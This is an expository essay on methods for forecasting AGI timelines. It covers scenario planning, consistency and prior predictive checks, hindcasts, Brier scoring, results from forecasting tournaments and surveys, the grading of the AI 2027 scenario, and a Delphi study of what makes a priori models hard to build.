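Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise their plans around a single predicted date. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They suggest choosing scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. They would also set triggers for reconsidering the plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it without being told which was more likely.

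Nobody can score a scenario that has no probability attached. If a report describes ten varied futures, one of them will probably resemble whatever happens, so its forecasts can't be shown to be wrong. Vague claims within a scenario have the same problem. Kokotajlo says that his predictions about chip factories weren't quantitative enough for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

Scenarios without numbers still rely on judgements of probability. The Centre discarded combinations it found implausible, and Sarma and colleagues want planners to choose plausible ones. Both need some idea of how unlikely a future has to be before they can ignore it, but neither gives a figure.

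How precisely a planner needs to know a scenario's probability depends on the decision. Suppose preparing for a scenario costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the scenario happened. The preparation is worth its cost if the probability is above 1%, so the planner doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 20%. However, if there is only enough money to prepare for one of two scenarios, and preparing for the other would prevent $300 billion of damage, the planner has to estimate whether the first is more than three times as likely as the second.

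The experts in the Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues seem to have recognised how hard this is. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the feasibility of scenario analysis at 4.08, but that of determining which AI scenarios are most probable at only 2.86. Forecasters can make the task easier by assigning probabilities to broad groups of scenarios, such as all those in which progress stalls before 2030, since any single detailed story has a probability close to zero. They can also give ranges. If they can defend only a range of 2% to 40% for a scenario, that justifies the $1 billion preparation, but it may not be enough to choose between the two.

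## Testing a forecast before its outcome is known

A planner choosing between two scenarios needs to know how far to trust the forecasts behind them. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but forecasters can catch some bad ones before the outcome is known. They can check a model for contradictions as soon as they build it, test it on past data, and then score its predictions for the next year or two.

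### Checking that the numbers fit together

The chance that something happens by 2100 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2070. This sounds too obvious to need checking, but experienced forecasters get it wrong. After the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a follow-up survey asked participants about a year in which world output would be more than 15% above its previous record. Hadshar gives the results:

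| Group | Chance by 2070 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

All three groups gave a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070. Consistent answers would produce consistent averages and medians, so if the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves. This may be because the 2070 question called the event "transformative AI" and defined it by the growth in output, while the 2100 question asked only about output.

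Forecasters can also check their forecasts for consistency by comparing a direct answer with one they reach through a model. Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's biological anchors model, which gave a chance of about 3% that a developer could afford to train transformative AI by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. The superforecasters had also directly forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, with medians of 1%, 20.5% and 75% for the same years. The two sets are fairly close, considering that they describe different events. But the superforecasters had badly underestimated spending on training runs, which is one of the model's inputs, so this consistency doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

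### Simulating from the prior

Before fitting a model to data, a forecaster can draw values from the ranges chosen for its inputs, run the model, and examine the results. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check. It often shows that a seemingly cautious range produces absurd forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster starts from a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and thinks it will double about every six months. To be careful, she gives a 90% range of two to 18 months for the doubling time. With a doubling time of 18 months, the horizon after a year is 19 hours. With two months, it is 12 × 2^6, or 768 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work. Her range implies a 5% chance that the horizon will exceed that within a year. If she finds that probability far too high, she should narrow the range.

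A forecaster can also test a model by running it backwards. A two-month doubling time implies that the time horizon was 11 minutes a year earlier, but METR had already measured a model at around 50 minutes by then. Titotal found the interpolation mistake in the AI Futures Project's first model in much the same way. Laplace's rule of succession fails this kind of check because of what it would have predicted in 1956.

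A forecaster who uses this test to keep adjusting the inputs until the date looks reasonable will end up with a model that reproduces her original opinion. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report that they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values. It is safer to check implications that are far from the forecast itself, such as next year's horizon or last year's, and to keep the AGI date hidden until the inputs are final.

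### Sensitivity analysis and outside replication

In a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster changes one input at a time to see how far the forecast moves. As a test, it mainly shows whether the forecast depends on something the forecaster knows little about, as Cotra's forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

Changing inputs one at a time can mislead, because the effect of one may depend on the value of another. For example, in the AI Futures Project's first model, the required horizon mattered a great deal if every doubling took the same time, but much less if each doubling was faster than the last. Someone who varied the required horizon only in the second case would conclude that it hardly mattered. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by changing inputs together. Testing every combination of three values for each of ten inputs takes 3^10, or 59,049, runs, so they usually sample combinations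 at random.

This kind of testing can't reveal an input that the model leaves out or a mistake in its code. Outsiders are better placed to find those problems, but Sarma and colleagues note that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or test other assumptions, and that single teams or individuals build most of the influential models. They recommend that the institutions doing this work be independent of the companies whose future they forecast.

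Authors find some of their own mistakes. The August 2026 update describes two in the AI Futures Project's second model, which had been public since December 2025. The model left out the time developers need to retrain their systems with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs too likely. It also assumed that people were making today's progress without help from AI. As AI's help grew, this assumption made the model predict the automated coder too early.

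Rerunning the original code would have reproduced both errors. A more demanding replication would give another team only the written description and ask them to build the model from scratch. If the two versions produce different dates, either somebody has made a mistake or the description omits something important.

### Hindcasts

A *hindcast* is a forecast made with only the data available at some past date, then compared with what happened. For example, METR's 50% time horizon for one of the best models in February 2025 was around 50 minutes, and the table extends that figure by a year using three doubling times.

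| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 2.7 hours |
| 4.5 months (the AI Futures Project's figure in April 2025, for 80% horizons) | 5.3 hours |
| 89 days (METR's estimate in January 2026) | 14 hours |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The last row looks like an excellent forecast, but METR calculated the 89-day figure from models released during most of the year in question. A forecaster in early 2025 could have used only the first two rows, and both were much too low. (METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough.)

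Knowing the outcome can affect a forecaster's choice of model. Suppose she tries 20 versions of a model on the same past data, and each has a 10% chance of fitting well by luck. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one fits well is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If she then publishes only the successful one, its hindcast (a forecast of events that have already happened) is very little evidence that the model forecasts well. The same thing happens without any dishonesty when researchers in a field try many models and remember the ones that worked. Anyone building a hindcast for 2012 today also knows that computation turned out to be important, and would probably make it the main input, which few people would have done in 2012.

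A language model tested on an old question may have seen the answer in its training data. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the models submit their forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that most claims of AI systems matching the best human forecasters relied on questions that had already resolved. Researchers haven't reliably reproduced those results in live tests, and as of May 2026 the best human forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus still beat individual AI systems.

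A forecast recorded before the outcome is known can't be adjusted to fit it. Cotra's 2020 projections, checked against what had happened by 2025, are therefore a better test of her method than any hindcast. The record of older forecasts is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

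Hindcasts can test how well a model predicts growth in computation or time horizons, since there are historical data on both. But even with better procedure, they can't test how much computation or how long a time horizon AGI requires.

### How little waiting reveals

A forecaster could simply wait to see whether AGI arrives. Suppose one model gives it a 10% chance each year and another gives it 2%, and that she considers the two models equally likely to be right. The probability of five years passing without AGI is 0.9^5, or 59%, under the first model and 0.98^5, or 90%, under the second. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the first model after those five years is

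0.59 / (0.59 + 0.90) ≈ 40%.

The models differ by a factor of five, but five years of evidence has lowered the probability she gives the first model only from 50% to 40%. After ten years it would still be 30%, and it would take about 35 years to fall to 5%.

An intermediate indicator can be far more informative. Suppose the first model implies a 70% chance that some time horizon will pass a given length next year, and the second implies 30%. If the horizon falls short, the odds of the first model against the second are multiplied by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Ten years without AGI would have the same effect. The indicator is informative only because the two models disagree about it. If both gave it 70%, the result would not help a forecaster choose between them, however accurate the measurement.

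### Scoring and calibration

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

For example, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Their score on that question is

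(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95.

The AI experts said 8.6% and score 0.84. If it had not happened, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, she expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* = *q*.

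A forecaster is *well calibrated* if events to which she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Someone else says 60% for 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.15 because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

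Both measures need many questions. An event with a 10% chance of happening in each of ten independent trials has a 35% chance of never happening, and in that case a forecaster who said 1% each time would look better than one who correctly said 10%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and participants debated the questions and revised their answers again. The tournament had 59 questions and offered prizes for accuracy on those about 2024 and 2030.

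By mid-2025, 38 forecasts had resolved, out of 172 by the Institute's count, which apparently treats different dates as separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
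|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. They overestimated progress in green technology, where the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts may therefore have been more accurate about AI partly because experts tend to expect fast progress in their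 own fields.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

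Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Metaculus reports that its own users' combined forecasts on AI questions clearly beat naive baselines. It was responding to a claim that these forecasts did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, and argues that the claim relied on a small subset of those questions. The two results don't really conflict, because a "naive" baseline can be anything from guessing 50% to fitting a trend, which is much harder to beat.

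### Whether near-term accuracy carries over

The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. But participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters had no distinctive view of the danger from AI.

This means the scores can't settle the argument between optimists and pessimists. Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods, since nobody knows yet which long-term forecasts are right.

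Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found something similar in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, in which 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025. Those who expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if they interpret the scores differently. In that case, benchmark questions can't separate the two camps, just as the indicator to which both models gave 70% couldn't separate the models. A more useful question would be about something the camps disagree on, such as how much work companies hand over to AI once it passes a given test.

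Some of the tournament's remaining AI questions resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%, although only five AI experts answered. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will hardly distinguish the groups, because they gave that outcome 99% and 91%.

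### Forecasts one year ahead

AI Digest recruited people for its survey mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task by 2030. They made their forecasts around the end of 2024, while OpenAI was announcing its o3 model. Two of the starting scores below have a second figure, which includes o3.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
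|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, or 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

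The benchmark forecasts were rather good. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting value. The correct starting value, for the end of 2024, was about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by the median forecaster's growth factor of 3.4 gives about $22 billion, which is still well below the actual result.

Cotra came third out of 421 people. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had overestimated almost every benchmark and predicted revenue of only $17 billion. Someone can rank near the top despite a large error if most of the others make it too, so forecasters need to know the size of the errors as well as the ranking.

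She has since registered forecasts for the end of 2026. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have reported by then is 24 hours, and she gives a 20% chance that it will be below 15 hours. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview has already ruled out a result below 15 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel was less accurate on a test of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) of 14% in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

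A reader pointed out that this set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while a prediction of 14% corresponds to about two. A model with an independent 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, and the best of many scores is more likely to be high by luck. Before GPT-5.2, different models had together solved three of the 15, and GPT-5.2 added only two. The forecast was too low, but a score that arrived five years early is weaker evidence about the speed of progress than it seems.

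In April and May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had recorded was 1.5 hours, the panel also forecast what it would be at the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

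Getting from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December would take 1.2 doublings in about eight months, or one about every seven months. METR's estimates of the doubling time for recent models' 50% horizons were much shorter, at 89 and 131 days. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, so they seem to have expected the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 hours to eight, to take three or four years. They may have had good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but a facilitator could have found out whether they meant it by showing them what their two answers implied.

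These results don't support a simple correction for forecasters' bias. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, but raising every later forecast to compensate would have made the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified less accurate.

### Correlated questions

The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the tournament probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been the product of these probabilities, about 1 in 32,000, and the forecasts would look extremely overconfident. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The forecasts would still look poor, but the combined result would be nearly 750 times more likely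 than under independence.

The formula for correlated experts also applies to questions. If the typical correlation between a forecaster's errors on any two questions is 0.2 (an invented figure), 38 questions are worth

38 / (1 + 37 × 0.2) ≈ 4.5

independent ones. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of ability. Getting all five roughly right may therefore amount to little more than a single good guess about how much AI would improve in a year.

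Forecasters can reduce the problem by choosing questions that one surprise wouldn't all affect in the same way. Cotra listed five tasks she expected AI systems to manage by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five she expected to remain out of reach, such as organising a wedding with 100 guests. She was about 80% confident in each prediction. Faster progress than she expected would help her on the first list and hurt her on the second, so misjudging the pace can't ruin her whole score. But a good overall score could hide that misjudgement, so a grader should also check each list separately.

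### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025 and has since used early outcomes to grade it. It estimated a pace of progress for each quantity, where 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. In February 2026 it put the overall pace for 2025 at about 0.65.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October, while the scenario's leading company reached $500 billion by June, so the rise took about six months instead of two. Computing power grew mostly at the predicted pace.

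Combining these figures requires a choice of weights. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to keep those seven from dominating, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower range because most of their uncertainty concerns what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, but the choice of weights matters as much as most of the individual results.

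A forecast's grade can depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

The grade for *AI software R&D uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research as a whole, has a different problem. (This factor is lower than coding uplift because faster coding doesn't give researchers more computing power for experiments.) The grade was 17%, mostly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point, as one of the graders explains in a comment on Second Thoughts. The project wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. It now thinks uplift at the end of 2025 was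 about what it had believed uplift to be at the beginning of that year. Uplift may have grown at a reasonable rate from a lower base, but the grade makes it look as if growth had almost stopped.

In August 2026 the project revised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. This isn't clear evidence that progress had accelerated, because the project had also changed the list of predictions it graded. It had removed the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slower than predicted, and about computing power in late 2025, and had split uplift into separate figures for public and internal systems. To measure a change in pace, it would need to grade the same list twice.

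The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. AI agents appeared but were not widely used, as the scenario predicted, although the leading American companies were closer together than expected. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and concentrating computing power in them, but the authors have seen no sign of this. They are grading their own work, although they published the list of quantitative predictions and results.

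Kokotajlo uses the pace to adjust his forecast. The scenario puts automated coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff adds roughly another six and 12 months, which moves the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. This second adjustment comes from the project's model, which nobody has tested over that period.

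A pace of 65% is also an unclear measure of the judgement behind the scenario. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Both already expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, so the grade is stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against their forecasts.

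### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Prizes for accuracy can't motivate forecasters if the answer won't be known until 2100. For its long-term questions, the 2022 tournament therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of others. In a simple version, the organisers give two panels the same question and don't let them communicate. Each person predicts the other panel's median, and the closest predictions win. Someone who believes the other panel is competent and trying hard has a reason to study the evidence, because they expect the other panel to do the same.

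The organisers can pay out immediately, and they also learn something about how reliable the forecasts are. If two separate panels reach medians of 10% and 12%, the answer probably doesn't depend much on who was on each panel. If they reach 2% and 40%, neither figure deserves much trust.

Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both panels share. If two groups of superforecasters had faced the Mathematical Olympiad question in 2022, a member who predicted that the other group would say 2% would probably have won a prize. But the event happened, so a 2% forecast of it has a Brier score of 0.96, nearly the worst possible. The method can also penalize people who know more than the other forecasters. An expert who has good private reasons to believe the probability is 60%, but expects the other panel to say 10%, gets the best score by answering 10%.

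Organisers could test the method on short-term questions by checking whether the people who best predict the other panel's forecasts also best predict what happens. If they do, that would support using the method for questions about next year's benchmarks. Using it for questions about 2100 would still require assuming that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, and the tournament's results so far give little reason to assume that.

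Predictions about a panel are also easy to mistake for predictions about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its monthly panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for what had happened. Readers pointed out the difference, and the Institute corrected both its report and the announcement, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist might answer 23% because she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and that everybody would recognise it, or because she is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway.

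## Why experts rate such models important but hard to build

People who work on AI forecasting already had doubts about a priori models in 2020, before most of today's models existed. That year, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel to rate how important various research questions were and how feasible they were to answer. One question was how to develop the best qualitative and quantitative a priori models.

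The researchers invited 32 experts in economics, technology forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, the experts listed the questions and methods they thought the field should prioritise. The researchers merged similar answers and sent back a list. In the second round, 12 of the experts rated 38 questions and 29 methods from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for feasibility. They could skip items, so most questions got only seven to eleven ratings.

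This was a fairly limited Delphi study. The experts could discuss the list anonymously between rounds, but they made only two minor comments, and nobody revised a rating after seeing the others'.

### How much the ratings show

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How effective long-term forecasting of AI can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |
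| How to combine and report metrics | 4.09 | 4.31 |
| How to develop the best a priori models | 3.93 | 2.78 |
| How to model AI progress | 3.76 | 3.21 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The importance score for a priori models is only 0.10 above the average. It comes from nine ratings with a standard deviation of 1.02, so its standard error is 1.02/√9, or 0.34. Another nine experts could easily have put it below the average, and 17 of the 38 questions scored higher. (An average score on this list is still fairly high praise, since every question was there because at least one expert had proposed it as a priority.)

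The feasibility score is stronger evidence. The eight experts' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.70, which gives a standard error of 0.25. The score of 2.78 is therefore about 2.3 standard errors below the average, and its 95% confidence interval, about 2.2 to 3.4, barely includes the average.

If the experts had considered all 38 questions equally feasible, chance alone would have given about one of them a score as low as that of a priori models. Four scored that low, including long-term forecasting, which is nearly four standard errors below the average. So the panel probably did find a priori models harder than most of the other topics, but "average importance, low feasibility" describes the result better than "important but hard".

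These calculations treat the raters as a random sample, which they weren't. Five of the 15 participants had never published on AI forecasting but had helped to develop forecasting platforms, while all 17 people who didn't take part had published on it. Platform developers are used to questions that resolve, so they may be harder on models of events that haven't happened. A question could also score low because the eight people who rated it happened to be strict.

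The panel also underrated the question of how natural language processing affects AI's capabilities, giving it a below-average importance of 3.34 in the year OpenAI released GPT-3. With only nine widely spread ratings, that score can't be distinguished from the average either, but few forecasters would rank the question so low today.

### Feasible methods, but not a feasible model

The experts were more optimistic about methods than about questions.

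| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combining statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Theoretical models | 3.98 | 3.30 |
| Bayesian methods | 3.88 | 4.05 |
| Expert adjustment of a model's output | 3.80 | 4.60 |
| Delphi studies | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Average of all methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |

On average, the experts rated the methods as more feasible than important, and the questions as more important than feasible. Among the ingredients of an a priori model, Bayesian updating, extrapolation and expert adjustment (as when Lifland moved his model's date by hand) all scored above 4 for feasibility. The exception was theoretical models at 3.30, although only six people rated them and those six disagreed a lot.

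One explanation is that the parts of such a model are usable, but the combined model isn't trustworthy. No trend available for extrapolation reaches as far as AGI, and experts can correct the model's forecasts only if they know which way it is wrong.

Another explanation is that the experts called a method feasible if someone could carry it out, but a question feasible only if someone could answer it. Anybody can apply Bayes' rule to invented likelihoods. The question also asked for the *best* a priori models, and building a model is much easier than showing that it is better than the alternatives. Davidson's first forecast, for example, needs four inputs and a few lines of algebra, but nobody can yet show whether it is better than Cotra's.

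Gruetzemacher's team didn't define "a priori model" for the panel, and the organisers had paraphrased most of the questions, so the raters may have had different kinds of model in mind.

### What makes the models hard

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't explain the low score. They say that combining indicators is challenging, but that doing so in an a priori model with a specified scope could be very useful. Elsewhere they discuss what makes AI forecasting difficult in general. The same difficulties may have led the panel to mark a priori models down, but this is an inference.

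Vague targets may be part of the reason the experts were pessimistic about the models, but they can't be the whole reason if the experts thought they could make the targets clearer. The paper suggests that AI timelines are less valuable because they predict abstract, poorly defined notions. But the panel gave above-average feasibility scores to breaking abstract AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast (3.64) and to defining measures of progress towards targets (3.65).

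Even with a more precise target, forecasters still have to guess the shape of the progress curve and decide how close to the target is close enough. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others that divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, based on a theory of human abilities, and gives each AI system a score. GPT-4 scores 27%, and GPT-5, released about 29 months later, scores 57%. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in early 2029. A logistic curve through the same points reaches 95% in the second half of 2030 and 99% in late 2033, but never reaches 100%.

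A theory would help connect a language model's error rate to its performance on tasks. Scaling laws predict the error rate, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that nobody understood well what a given rate implied for performance on future tasks. They add that progress on individual tasks is often much less smooth than improvement in the error rate.

Smooth progress can look abrupt. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right, and it gets each step right independently with the same probability.

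| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

Someone who measured only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time, then a sudden jump. Sarma and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that some apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities disappear when researchers use a smoother measure. That is encouraging for forecasters only if they know which steps a task needs and can measure them separately, which is not the case for the whole job of a software engineer.

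Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may be in what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't agree on what counts as evidence or even on which questions to ask. More data might not settle disputes in such a field. For example, one researcher might see a rising benchmark score as progress towards general intelligence, while another sees a system getting better at imitating the benchmark.

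### Too few results, and trends that break

The panel's high score for validation seems to conflict with its low score for a priori models. If researchers can validate forecasts, they should be able to find out which model is best. (The paper's text at one point calls validation the most feasible question as well as the most important, but in its own table seven questions have higher feasibility scores.)

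Experts probably rate such models important but hard to build because they can validate forecasts about the next few years, while the models people most want predict later events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it an open question whether near-term progress can validate longer-term forecasts before their outcomes are known.

Near-term results help forecasters with near-term questions, but forecasters of AGI have had no such feedback. Sarma's team describes an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. In the first year, both AI experts and superforecasters expected much less progress than occurred. By the second year, the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Feedback seems to have helped one group within a year or two, though this is a single experiment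 with few questions.

Even a model that fits the past well can fail when the process behind the trend changes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues single out discontinuous progress as a challenge for modelling AI. Breakthroughs, a shortage of training data or a collapse in investment could break a trend. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Developers may find substitutes, such as AI-generated text, but forecasters can't judge from past growth rates how well these will work.

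The risk that a trend will break accumulates over time. If a trend had a 10% chance of ending each year (an illustrative figure), it would have an 81% chance of lasting two years but only a 35% chance of lasting ten. A forecaster who has identified the trend correctly could therefore be right to rely on it for next year but still have good reason to doubt that it will last the decade.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

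An AI forecast can become more or less accurate because many people believe it. A forecast of rapid progress may attract money that speeds up development, or it may alarm governments into slowing development down.

Suppose the actual wait for AGI depends on the wait that most people expect:

actual wait = *a* + *b* × forecast wait

If *b* is positive, early forecasts bring AGI closer, and if *b* is negative, they delay it. The table uses two invented cases.

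| Forecast wait | Actual wait if *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5 | Actual wait if *a* = 30 and *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 30 years | 25 years | 15 years |

A forecast of 20 years comes true in both cases, so an accurate forecast is still possible. In general, it is *a*/(1 − *b*), but to calculate it the forecaster has to know both how hard AGI is and how people will react to the forecast, and nobody has measured *b* for AI.

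The sign of *b* also affects how accurate a bad forecast appears. In the first case, a forecast of 10 years is wrong by only five years, because it partly causes the outcome it predicts. In the second case, the same forecast is wrong by 15 years.

If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0, every forecast comes true. Moore's law was perhaps a mild version of this. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Its long success is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems.

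AI forecasting may have a similar loop. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI are often those making the boldest claims about its timing. A forecaster who treats their spending as independent evidence that AGI is near may be counting the companies' own forecasts twice. The spending still matters as an input because it buys chips whatever the motive. But companies may also invest because they fear falling behind a competitor, without being confident that AGI is near.

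### The record of long-range forecasts

Long-term forecasting had the lowest feasibility score of all 38 questions, although seven of the nine people who rated its importance gave it at least a 4. There is surprisingly little evidence about how well it works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute this to the imprecision of old forecasts, citing a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy. Most old long-term forecasts were too imprecise to score rigorously, so researchers haven't been able to tell from them whether long-term forecasting works well or badly.

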